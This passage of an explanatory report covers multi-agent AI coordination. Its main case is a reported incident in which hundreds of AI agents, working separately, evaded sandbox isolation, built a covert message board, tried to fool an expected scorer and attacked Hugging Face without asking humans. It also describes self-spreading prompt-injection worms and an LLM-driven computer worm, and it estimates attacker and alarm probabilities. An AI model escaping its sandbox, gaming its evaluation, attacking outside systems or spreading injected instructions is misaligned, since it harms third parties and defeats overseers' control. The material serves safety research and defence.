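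Partial progress is useful on these problems because one agent can start from another's best attempt. Park and colleagues say that independent agents may do better when computing power is limited or when there is no clear sign of whether an attempt is getting closer. Much of hacking gives no such sign. For example, a login attempt fails in the same way whether the password is nearly right or completely wrong. But once one agent finds a working method, others can use it at once, as they did in the July 2026 swarm, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*.

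### When agents get in one another's way

In a search for flaws, an agent that misses one does not spoil the others' work. Anthropic also asked swarms of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game in 12 hours, a task in which the agents' work had to fit together. With 80 agents, two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each proposed around 900 changes but merged only a small share of them into the game, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly because their agents kept to their own files. Only Sonnet 5's agents shared files and still merged most of their changes.

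The games the agents made together were poor in every case. Assigning roles in advance, or naming one agent as chief executive, made little difference. This suggests that assigning a hierarchy is not enough to produce coordination. The agents also have to use it, and they need a way to tell whether their joint product is any good.

Conflicting instructions caused much worse trouble. Anthropic asked three copies of one model to translate the same program on a shared machine, each into a different programming language, and told none of them about the others. Copies of every model tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another out of accounts, wrote programs that kept shutting down the others' work, and disguised their own code as someone else's.

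The three agents had identical weights but acted as opponents because their goals differed. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of 120 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not end at all. More capable models were not reliably more cooperative, since the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before negotiating.

The workers in a planned attack would normally have compatible goals, so an attacker can avoid most conflicts between them by dividing the job properly. Conflict is more likely to happen by accident, when two groups' agents enter the same victim's network and each finds the other changing passwords or stopping programs.

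### A commander against an auction

Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh (2026), in *Consensus Within, Competition Between*, compared central and distributed control in a simplified simulation with an opponent. Four defenders guarded an area on a flat map for 40 seconds against two or four intruders, and language models made the decisions on both sides. The researchers tested three kinds of defending team:

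- **Commander.** One defender's model assigned a task to every defender, such as chasing an intruder, guarding a position or scouting.
- **Auction.** Each defender scored the tasks open to it, and the defenders exchanged these bids until each task had one taker. No agent ran the auction.
- **Independent.** Each defender used the same scores but simply took the task it rated highest.

Each team played from 30 starting positions under five network conditions, for 900 games in all. In games without false reports, intruders got into the area 15 percent of the time against the auction team, 32 percent against the commander's team and 29 percent against the independent team. Almost all of the difference came from games with four intruders.

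The auction worked largely by preventing duplication. On a perfect network, two or more independent defenders had chosen the same task in 68 percent of the checks, while this never happened on the auction team. The commander also rarely gave the same task to more than one defender, but it left the defenders at their posts and ordered scouting in only 16 of 39,077 assignments. The intruders therefore went unseen 59 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for the auction team.

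Part of the commander's poor result came from how one weak model behaved. All the teams ran on a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but the auction team also used a scoring formula that the researchers had carefully designed. When the researchers let the small model rewrite much of the formula, intruders got through in 53 percent of games. When they made a much stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the commander, intruders got through in 8 of 60 games on the perfect network, compared with 15 of 60 with the small model.

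The effect of a bad network has more to do with central control itself. When the defenders' radios had a short range, only 61 percent of the commander's orders to change task arrived, and intruders got through 18 percentage points more often than on the perfect network. With bursts of lost messages, the increase was 10 points. The auction team's result changed by at most 5 points under any condition, because a defender that lost contact could still act on its own bids. The margins of error are wide, and of the increases under the commander, only the one from short radio range is clearly distinguishable from chance.

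In the games with false reports, a compromised defender gave its team the wrong position for an intruder. The commander accepted at least one false report in 55 of 60 games. Compared with games without false reports, intruders got through 12 percentage points more often against the commander's team, 5 points more against the auction team and 3 points more against the independent team, again with wide margins of error. With GPT-6.1 Sol in command, intruders got through in only 4 of the 60 games with false reports, so a capable commander may cope well with one unreliable member. Ullah and colleagues never tested a compromised commander, which would be the most damaging case for a centralised team.

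### A thousand agents on one proof

The largest of these teams worked on mathematics. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, written by dozens of agents in 11 days. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a map of which statements depend on which others, so they could find unproved statements that were ready to work on.

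*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a repeat of the project with one lead agent and 999 helpers. They worked without Prove2Me and had no researcher directing them. They used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. They completed the proof in 28.7 hours with a third of the tokens used in the earlier project, and their proof was a seventh as long. The improvement was partly due to a newer model and to starting with 47 results that the earlier project had already proved.

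The limits that Kim and colleagues found do not seem to apply to the 1,000 agents. They concluded that under a fixed token budget, each agent has too little left for reasoning once a team exceeds three or four members. But their teams shared a few thousand tokens per trial, whereas the 1,000 agents used about 2 billion, or 2 million each. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent in teams of about eight, and more in larger teams. This figure does not measure the quality of the applications.

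Such a large team was workable because the proof divided into thousands of statements that agents could prove separately. A program also checked every proof, which kept false results out of the shared proof. But when Martin and his colleagues ran 100 agents on one shared machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

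### Which results carry over to attacks

The findings on search apply most directly to attacks. Anthropic's swarm looked for flaws in real software, and an attacker can do the same on a private copy of a program, with no defender watching and no deadline. The proof result applies mainly to the parts of an attack that a program can check with little computation.

The auction result matters for agents inside a victim's network, where firewalls and shutdowns can cut them off from whoever directs them. Agents that can choose their next task locally would lose less when this happens. The comparison is loose because the simulated defenders were guarding a small area together and the intruders' communications were always perfect.

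None of these experiments tested an attacking team against a defender that responds at normal speed. Qi and colleagues left out responding defenders and consider their results a lower bound on the benefit of coordination in a full intrusion. That is doubtful, since a defender would also add to the drawbacks of coordination. The simulated game paused while each model decided. The small model typically took 2 seconds to answer and GPT-6.1 Sol took 5.7. These delays would be a serious handicap in a 40-second game but would hardly matter in an intrusion that lasts for hours.

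A defender who responds changes both simple calculations. If each of 300 attempts against one network has a 1 percent chance of raising an alarm, the defender has a 95 percent chance of at least one alarm, by the same formula that gave the attacker a 95 percent chance of success. Spreading the attempts over 300 organisations avoids much of this problem, because an alarm at one does not automatically warn the rest.

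In a chain, extra agents can make an attack faster but also more likely to raise an alarm. If each try in the earlier ten-step chain takes ten minutes, one agent that retries after each failure makes about 12 tries and needs about two hours. Three agents that all try each step at the same time have the same 92 percent chance of success and finish in 100 minutes, but they make 30 tries. If each try has a 1 percent chance of raising an alarm, the risk of an alarm rises from about 12 percent to 26 percent. The faster method makes sense only if the defender would need less than two hours to shut the attack out but more than 100 minutes to act on an alarm.

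## How separate agents coordinated without an assigned leader

In most experiments on teams of agents, researchers give the agents a shared task and a way to communicate. OpenAI gave neither to the agents it was testing in July 2026, but they found a place to leave messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face together. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. Each agent ran in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and OpenAI intended the agents to have no contact with one another.

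OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, carried out a separate investigation at OpenAI's offices. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were instances of one research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

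The investigators spent six days on site and worked from about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They could not read that much themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. One of these agents left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. Wijk and colleagues warn that the analysis may make the coordination look more impressive than it was. The record of which agent wrote each message is more reliable. In a check of 100 random messages, the investigators matched 99 to an agent whose transcript they had.

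OpenAI chose the dates that the investigators examined and could remove confidential details from their text. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions, except where they note it.

### How the message board began

The agents had separate sandboxes but installed software from the same internal package store, Artifactory. In May, an agent in a training run could not reach a file that its task required. It left a note in Artifactory asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and over time the notes became a message board.

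On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory and caused an outage. OpenAI replaced Artifactory with a fresh copy two days later, erasing the messages, and restarted the tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that agents used a completely different method to rebuild the board two days after OpenAI cleared it.

An agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 started the new board late on 8 July. After about seven hours, it had concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed traffic from other agents and found that it could create folders in Artifactory, so it used a folder name to ask them for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953.

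Other agents had set up a smaller board elsewhere in Artifactory about five hours earlier, but PHASEONE10841 did not know about it. It also did not recognise that it had helped start the second board, and in its reasoning it described the other agents as having discovered messaging at the same time. The idea therefore did not depend on one unusually inventive agent, and erasing the old messages had not removed whatever led agents to look for a channel.

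### From requests for help to joint projects

At first the agents mostly asked one another questions. Many were stuck because the flaw they had to use could not produce the flag. Within hours, they found a general way to work out the flags instead of breaking into the programs as instructed. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way.

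OpenAI did not use such a check. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags. Hundreds of agents instead spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer they expected. This led to the attack on Hugging Face, where they hoped to find information about how the scorer worked.

The message board helped this mistake persist. PHASEONE10841 told a new agent with the same task, as fact, that the scorer was strict. The group did correct other errors. When one agent predicted the time of the next wave of system resets, others soon showed that the prediction was wrong. Any agent could observe a reset, but the scorer ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and its run had ended.

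Because of this obstacle, some agents ran experiments whose results only other agents could use. They set up automatic messages to reach the board after they had submitted their answers, when they could no longer see the results, and a malfunction could make them fail their own task. After several failures, one agent's message revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer, and later agents used this to design better experiments.

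By 13 July the group still had no general way to fool a scorer. Wijk and colleagues could not determine how much of the coordination had helped and how much had been a distraction.

The attack started on the morning of 9 July, when PHASEONE10841 asked whether anyone had credentials for Hugging Face. Another agent found working credentials that people had exposed on the internet, and posted them on 10 July. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to read data from Hugging Face's servers. A second agent reproduced the method and shared it. A third dropped its existing project, posted an alert and created a place on the board to organise the work.

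During this surge, the board had 533 active agents that had been there for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90 percent of them then joined the attack, though some may have taken part only briefly. These 533 are a different group from the roughly 700 agents that took part overall. At the height of the attack, about 60 percent of the board's messages and files concerned Hugging Face.

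### Leaders that nobody appointed

The agent that did most to organise the earlier projects arrived about ten hours after the board began. It was the newcomer with the same task as PHASEONE10841 but a much larger budget, which let it work longer. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects, and Wijk and colleagues describe the newcomer as PHASEONE10841's successor.

The successor reasoned that a broad coalition was possible but that too many agents were duplicating one another's work. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10 percent of those on the board while it was active. Its share fell from about 20 percent on 9 July to about 5 percent by 11 July, when its activity dropped and other coordinators became busier. These percentages are rough because they compare figures from two methods of identifying assignments.

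The successor's influence extended beyond the agents it wrote to, because they often passed parts of the work to others. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random, and 9 had at some point received work that traced back to the successor. Because the sample was small, the true share could be from about 15 to 50 percent. Even on the successor's busiest day, other agents sent about four-fifths of the assignments.

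Few of the agents' messages were attempts to direct others. Between 7 and 13 July, agents posted about 37,000 messages that shared information or ideas, about 19,000 questions or requests, and about 3,800 messages that coordinated work, such as plans, claims to a task and orders to wait. These counts somewhat understate the coordinators' importance, since one assignment could occupy an agent for hours.

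Different agents led the attack on Hugging Face. The successor sent some assignments but was not one of the main coordinators. An agent that had found a way for the group to run its own code on Hugging Face's servers became important. It and several others assigned agents to separate "lanes" of work.

No agent had formal authority over another, so an agent could lead only if others chose to follow it. The successor had time and a file of useful notes, and the later leader had shown it could make progress. In Anthropic's game-building swarms, by contrast, naming one agent chief executive made little difference. One explanation is that the leaders on the message board had resources or results to offer, while a title gave the other agents nothing they needed.

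### Ownership, vetoes and signatures

As projects grew, agents began to name an *owner* for a task or file and to post messages telling others to hold, stop or accept a veto, to avoid spoiling each other's work.

In one case, a team of agents kept a shared file in Artifactory that only its owner was supposed to change. The file disappeared while the owner was not responding. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It looked for a precedent and found that a teammate had once waited and then acted, so it announced a countdown. When nobody objected, it restored the file. The owner later returned, thanked it and agreed not to make further changes.

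Other attempts to coordinate worked badly. One agent proposed a riskier action, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when no reply came. Another posted an order to hold, then discovered that someone had since overwritten its files. Nothing enforced the rules, and an agent could miss a message or ignore it.

Another weakness was that anyone could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action. Agents then began adding cryptographic signatures, which let a reader check that a message came from whoever had first claimed a name. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had posted keys for checking signatures and had sent 429 signed messages between them. At least one reader considered checking a signature but acted without doing so.

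Some conventions had more than one inventor. An agent created a personal mailbox on 9 July, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent apparently came up with the same idea independently, because the main list of messages had become too long. This second mailbox received replies, and similar ones spread. Wijk and colleagues also found that a later set of agents rediscovered the board after 13 July and adopted the signatures. A convention could therefore outlast the agents that introduced it, just as GTG-1002's written records let one operator take over from another.

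### When the coordinators' runs ended

Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to identify the eleven most important coordinators of the attack, and the runs of all eleven had ended by early that morning. Activity then fell sharply. The researchers think something outside the agents' control ended many of the runs, but do not know what.

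This is weak evidence that the attack depended on its leaders, because many ordinary members stopped at the same moment. The attack had also produced little that would help the agents fool a scorer. A search for a link between Hugging Face and the agents' own test programs had found nothing, and the successor seemed to lose interest. Any of these could have reduced activity by itself, and nobody has an example in which only the coordinators disappeared.

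The remaining agents continued, but were much less active. An agent that had helped introduce the signatures became an important coordinator on 13 July, mainly in renewed work against Artifactory. Hugging Face shut the agents out the same day. The group could therefore produce a new leader after losing its earlier ones, but the lower activity makes it hard to say how well the replacement worked.

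### The wiki and the British tests

A group of OpenAI agents had used an outside website in a similar way a few weeks earlier. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which four researchers published in September 2026, documents about 18,000 posts, mostly on DSEwiki, an almost abandoned German-language wiki. OpenAI confirmed its role, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. collusion.wiki concludes that these agents were probably separate from the group that attacked Hugging Face.

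The agents had to answer questions by looking up facts on the web, usually five questions in a row. They had plenty of time for the first question, but sometimes only about a minute for a later one. OpenAI had meant them to read the internet without writing to it. They found a way to write anyway, and used the wiki to ask for answers, pool results and share ways around their restrictions.

Agents took longer to start conversing on the wiki than on the July board. They first wrote to it on 24 May, posting lists of useful links, and began addressing one another around 16 June, when activity jumped. Three days later, an agent noticed that the site's administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and made a backup page with a name that would put it near the end. The edits stopped abruptly on 22 June, a day after the first visits from internet addresses linked to OpenAI.

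Someone racing to answer a question can benefit from an old post without ever meeting its writer. Sharing information this way needs much less direction than the July projects, in which several agents might work on one file. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the agents used 3,700 distinct names, but the number of agents is uncertain because each chose its own name and could have used several. The researchers had only the posts, not the agents' reasoning, so they could not establish why an agent followed another's advice or whether it took the advice as an instruction.

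There may be more such sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Most of the finds were a handful of posts each, and much of the activity had not been independently confirmed.

The third case involved another developer's model, but the evidence for coordination is much weaker. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found agents acting against real people and organisations during a cyber evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report* says the tests gave agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs of seven models and found that agents had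 taken 19 actions outside their instructions across 10 of those runs.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, according to ITPro's *Anthropic's Mythos AI tried to dupe devs in social engineering attack*. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, offering to cooperate on the same challenge. Lagonsin reports that agents in separate runs also appeared to reuse public material left by others, which an agent can do without any agreement with the agent that produced it. The British tests therefore show contact across runs, but on a far smaller scale than the division of work in July.

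### Why the agents cooperated

OpenAI did not ask its agents to help one another in the July tests. The two reports suggest that they did so because they were given impossible tasks, had been trained to work with other agents, deferred to their peers and had the same weights.

**Impossible tasks.** Of the 898 tasks that OpenAI used, 198 (22 percent) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. This is the strongest statistical evidence for any of the explanations.

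However, the effects of difficulty and time are hard to separate, because an agent that cannot finish keeps working and has longer to find the board. OpenAI found that participation rose with the amount of reasoning it allowed agents. The wiki also shows that agents may cooperate when their tasks are possible but rushed. An impossible task better explains why an agent looked for help than why it helped others.

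**Training to work as subagents.** OpenAI trains its leading models to divide tasks among subagents, which exchange information through an official collaboration tool. The company believes this habit spread to situations where the tool was unavailable. Its later review of training records found rare cases in which agents used improvised channels and training reinforced the behaviour. The review also found that the research model had trained while the earlier message board existed, so the model could have learned to use such boards directly, with less need to generalise from the official tool.

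The records are consistent with both routes but do not show how much each contributed. Measuring this would require comparing models trained with and without the collaboration tool, and OpenAI has not published such a comparison. In the training run OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant while its more serious forms increased sharply.

In *Import AI 472*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) predicts that more capable agents will increasingly create their own communication systems and form improvised groups. The training run supports a narrower claim, that agents came to use such channels in more consequential ways. Mythos 5's offer of cooperation suggests that the behaviour is not unique to OpenAI's models. Training could still be the cause, because Anthropic's models also work with subagents.

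Agents sometimes treated the board as an authority. One wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the others for consent. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person), and the first agent complied. But seeing what others did could also weaken an agent's restraint. After noting that attacking outside systems went beyond its task, one agent reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

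Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* describes how two stuck agents can push each other to keep looking for alternatives. A message board extended this kind of pressure to hundreds of agents and gave them somewhere other than a person to take their doubts. Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human. They found only three to six real examples, and none of those agents went through with it.

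Only a minority of agents seem to have joined the attack because of direct orders. An analysis agent labelled the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and it could assign more than one reason to each agent.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
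| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or division of work | 25 |
| A way to reset the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels in detail, and an agent's stated reasons may leave out some of what influenced it. Still, the large gap between the first row and the row for assignments suggests that most agents joined because they expected the attack to help with a problem they shared.

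Other agents immediately understood PHASEONE10841's first request, though it was so short that an outsider would have struggled to follow it. Wijk and colleagues suggest that copies of the same or similar models, working on similar tasks, share much of their context before they communicate. This would also help explain why several agents invented boards and mailboxes independently.

The agents that cooperated in July did not all have identical weights, since GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part. Their goals were compatible, because one method of fooling the scorer would have helped them all. Identical weights do not guarantee cooperation, as three copies of one model sabotaged one another when Anthropic gave them conflicting instructions.

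The explanations probably apply at different stages. A task that an agent could not solve gave it a reason to explore, and training made a message board a familiar solution. On the board, the agent found a group with a compatible goal and messages it could easily understand. The agents' instructions and surrounding software also mattered. In a test after the incident, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's software and general instructions. That test did not measure cooperation, so the same change might have a smaller effect on whether agents talk to one another.

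### Whether the group was one system

If a system means one set of weights, the attack was close to being the work of one system, since about 95 percent of the attacking agents ran on the research model. But tens of thousands of agents, across several models, had started on the same tests, and most never used the board. Shared weights therefore don't distinguish the agents that attacked Hugging Face from those that did not.

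The roughly 1,200 agents were separate running instances, each with its own context. One agent could learn what another had discovered only through a message or a file. The agents also needed signatures to establish who had written what, which a single agent working within its own context would not need.

The agents had no single coordinator. At least a dozen of them took important organising roles at different times, and most assignments came from agents other than the busiest organiser. In Kim and colleagues' notation, the agents created both the links between them (C) and the policy for coordinating their work (Ω). They shared a message pool and had temporary leaders. Decisions were spread widely, but information was highly centralised. Wijk and colleagues report an OpenAI estimate that the main board carried at least 95 percent of the unauthorised messages passing through Artifactory.

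The last sense, one operator or goal, applies only in part. OpenAI ran all the agents, so the "thin" identification of Arbel and colleagues would trace every action to that company. But OpenAI had not chosen the attack, and it had instructed each agent to use only the specified flaw.

The test for "thick" identification is whether the agents pursued a coherent set of goals. Some behaved as if they did. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated to end its run early for an experiment, but agreed after others urged it to sacrifice itself. However, it had already concluded that the scorer would probably reject its answer, so it may have believed it had little to lose.

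The agent that first proposed the automatic messages made the opposite choice. It had prepared an ambitious experiment of its own, but removed it minutes before submitting its answer because it decided that the risk to its task outweighed the value to the group. In the comparison with twins, these agents fell between two people with separate interests and one agent with two bodies.

The Cooperative AI Foundation argues that a group can have dangerous capabilities that none of its members has. The July agents fit this description even though they fail most tests for being one system. After its run ended, an agent could not learn how the scorer had treated its answer, but agents still on the board could learn this from the message it had left.

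## Attacks that spread with nobody directing them

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no appointed leader, but nearly all their communication passed through one message board. A *worm*, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, can spread without even a message board. Every copy follows the same rule, which is to find a vulnerable machine and start another copy there. In Kim and colleagues' notation, the list of links C can be empty, because the copies report to nobody. The damage depends on how many copies there are.

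### Ten minutes in 2003

The Slammer worm began spreading on 25 January 2003 among computers running Microsoft's database software. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives a lower bound of about 75,000 infected machines. The worm reached more than 90 percent of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first.

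The Slammer worm was 376 bytes long, about the length of a short paragraph. Each copy sent itself to random addresses as fast as its connection allowed, without waiting for replies. After about three minutes the copies were making 55 million attempts a second to spread, and growth slowed because they were competing for bandwidth. Many sites began blocking the traffic within an hour, but by then almost every vulnerable machine was infected. Slammer did nothing except copy itself, but its traffic put cash machines out of service and led to cancelled flights.

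Random choice partly replaces a coordinator because it keeps most copies of an attack program from trying the same addresses. In the first version of Code Red, a worm that attacked web servers in July 2001, a programming mistake gave every copy the same lists of "random" addresses, as Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) explain in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*. New copies tried addresses that old ones had already tried, and the worm never reached many machines. A corrected version appeared six days later and infected most of the vulnerable servers within a day.

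### The spread equation

Staniford and colleagues described Code Red's growth with an equation long used for epidemics:

di/dt = b·i(1 − i)

Here i is the share of vulnerable machines that have the worm, and b is the number of machines that one infected machine infects per hour at the start. The factor (1 − i) accounts for the growing share of attempts that reach already infected machines as the worm spreads.

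According to the equation, the ratio of infected to uninfected machines, i/(1 − i), grows by a factor of e^(bt) in t hours. Suppose one vulnerable machine in a million has the worm and b is 0.7 per hour, the rate that Staniford and colleagues estimated for Code Red's return in August 2001. Half the machines are infected when the ratio reaches 1. This millionfold increase takes ln(1,000,000)/0.7, or about 20 hours. After 13 hours, only about 1 percent are infected. A defender who first notices the worm at that point has less than seven hours before it infects half the machines.

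At July's rate of about 1.8 per hour, the 20 hours would fall to less than 8. The worm's code was the same in August, but owners had repaired more than half the vulnerable servers by then, so a random address was less likely to lead to a vulnerable one. So b depends on the targets as well as the worm.

Defenders also clean infected machines. If they clean a share g of them per hour, the equation becomes:

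di/dt = b·i(1 − i) − g·i

While i is still tiny, infections grow at the rate b − g, so the worm spreads only if b/g > 1. An infection lasts 1/g hours on average, so b/g is the average number of machines that one infected machine infects before somebody cleans it. To stop the worm with b at 0.7, defenders would have to clean machines within about 86 minutes on average, or about 12 seconds at Slammer's initial speed.

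Above the threshold, the infected share settles at 1 − g/b. For example, if b is 0.7 and g is 0.35, half the machines are infected at any one time. The formula assumes that a cleaned machine can catch the worm again. If owners also repair the flaw, the worm eventually runs out of machines to infect, but the starting threshold is the same. The formula also assumes that every machine can reach every other, which firewalls and separate networks prevent.

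### What an undirected attack gives up

The author of a simple worm has to make every decision before releasing it. Code Red's author programmed it to stop spreading at midnight on 19 July, but each copy relied on its host's clock. Some clocks were wrong, so a few copies kept spreading, and the worm spread again on 1 August, when its schedule allowed it to resume. Slammer had no way to slow down when its own traffic began to limit its spread.

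Such a worm also cannot switch to another method when the first stops working. WannaCry, a worm that encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017, depended on a flaw for which a patch had existed for months, as Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. The worm could not use that flaw to infect patched machines. A worm that scans at random also infects any machine it finds with the flaw, whereas the people behind GTG-1002 chose their targets.

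An attacker can recover some control by having the copies accept new instructions, and Staniford and colleagues discussed signed updates for this purpose. But the worm then becomes a *botnet*, a set of infected machines under remote control, and defenders can look for the channel the copies need to receive updates.

### Text that agents pass on

An agent can treat the text it reads as instructions. If the text also leads the agent to pass it on, the text can spread much like a worm, without needing a conventional software flaw. Three experiments from 2024 established the idea.

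**Morris II**, by Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, used AI email assistants that searched earlier messages before writing a reply. A harmful email entered the store of messages, and the assistant later copied the email's instructions into new emails, which carried them to other assistants. The researchers got assistants to send spam and leak personal data. They tested the method on Gemini Pro, ChatGPT 4.0 and LLaVA.

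**Agent Smith**, by Gu and colleagues, simulated up to a million agents that chatted in random pairs. One altered image in one agent's memory was enough to infect almost all of them. The researchers also derived how quickly agents would have to recover to stop the spread, but they had no practical defence that achieved this.

**Prompt Infection**, by Lee and Tiwari, showed that instructions can spread through teams of agents, even when the agents do not share all their messages. Marking which messages came from other agents reduced the spread considerably, but only when combined with other safeguards.

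When agents keep a shared memory that stores incoming text and images unchanged, the software does the copying. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether an idea could spread in a harder way, with agents adopting it from a conversation and then persuading others. They had a language model rewrite the starting text over many generations and kept the versions that spread best.

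In the first test, one of six agents on a coding project promoted an idea to the rest. A call for AI to dominate humans spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas, such as a love of whales, spread more easily. When the agent promoting the idea could contact only one other, the idea usually spread no further.

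The second test came closer to a worm. Agents met in pairs and lost their context after each session, so an idea survived only if an agent had saved it in a file. If each meeting passes the idea on with probability p, it tends to spread when an infected agent meets more than 1/p others. This is the same as the b/g threshold, but counted in meetings instead of hours. Agents that had saved the idea in a file loaded with their basic instructions passed it on 55 percent of the time, so two meetings each would be enough for it to spread. Agents that had saved it elsewhere passed it on 17 percent of the time and would need about six.

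Some ideas changed as they spread. After several meetings, a message about American dominance had become a note about the agents' dependence on a common type of processor and operating system, but it still spread just as well. The versions that kept their meaning included an instruction to copy the text exactly, which preserves the attacker's message but prevents it from adapting.

Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' instructions stopped nearly all of the spread. The warning still worked when the researchers tried to evolve texts that could get past it, and some warned agents persuaded infected ones to delete the text. The same methods also failed on a simulated social network, where agents were more suspicious and other posts diluted the message. Papadopoulos and colleagues found no very successful case on Moltbook, a real social network for agents.

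The Cooperative AI Foundation concludes from this work that the risk is currently easy to mitigate, but adds that the ideas likely to spread among real agents may be hard to reproduce in a test. A warning also helps only if an agent can recognise what it is being asked to pass on. The foundation considers it much harder to filter subliminal spread, in which one agent shifts another's behaviour through associations that neither notices. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that auditing or disabling agents' memory is also not enough.

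Agents can also influence one another without any specially designed text. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026), agents became more antisocial by playing repeated three-player games that rewarded exploitation. Repeating their original instructions often made this worse, while reinforcing the model's existing traits helped. The warning in *Mind Viruses* worked against a recognisable message, which was absent from these games.

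*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) describes a different kind of threshold. A group of agents that behaved well individually adopted a harmful position once a large enough minority held to it. The group kept that position after the minority left, so removing the agents that started the change would not reverse it. A single agent would not change the group's position, whereas in the spread equation a single infected machine can start an epidemic if b/g is above 1.

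### A worm with a model inside

In Morris II the language model was mainly the target and the means of spread. Guan and colleagues built a worm that uses a model to plan its attacks. It looks for a weakness in each machine, writes an attack to exploit it, and tries something else if the attack fails. The researchers ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, and withheld the details that would help someone rebuild it.

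On average the worm gained full control of 23 machines and started working copies on 20. Only 44 percent of its attempts to take control succeeded. The others failed mostly because the model wrote faulty code, but later copies retried the machines that earlier ones had failed to enter. The worm could also use flaws made public after its model's training ended. On three machines with such flaws, it succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts after reading public descriptions of them. Patching one flaw was enough to close WannaCry's route, but it would leave this worm with others to try.

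This flexibility made the worm slow. It needed hundreds of calls to the model for each target and took about five days to reach half the network. It might spread even more slowly elsewhere, because in the test every machine had at least one exploitable flaw, nothing defended the network, and the worm's copies used a shared pool of processors that the researchers supplied.

Its copies also reserved targets through a coordination service, so that two copies would not attack the same machine, and they shared stolen passwords. They were a swarm without a leader, but with some of the links between copies that a simple worm lacks.

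### The computing power each copy needs

Slammer could run on any machine it could enter, but Guan and colleagues' worm uses an open-weight model from 2025 that needs a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory. Only five of the 33 machines in the test network counted as having one. Copies on the others, which included small connected devices, sent their requests to a machine with a GPU. Guan and colleagues say that the worm has no single point of failure because requests can move to another GPU. But if defenders cleaned every GPU machine that the remaining copies could reach, those copies would have no model to plan with.

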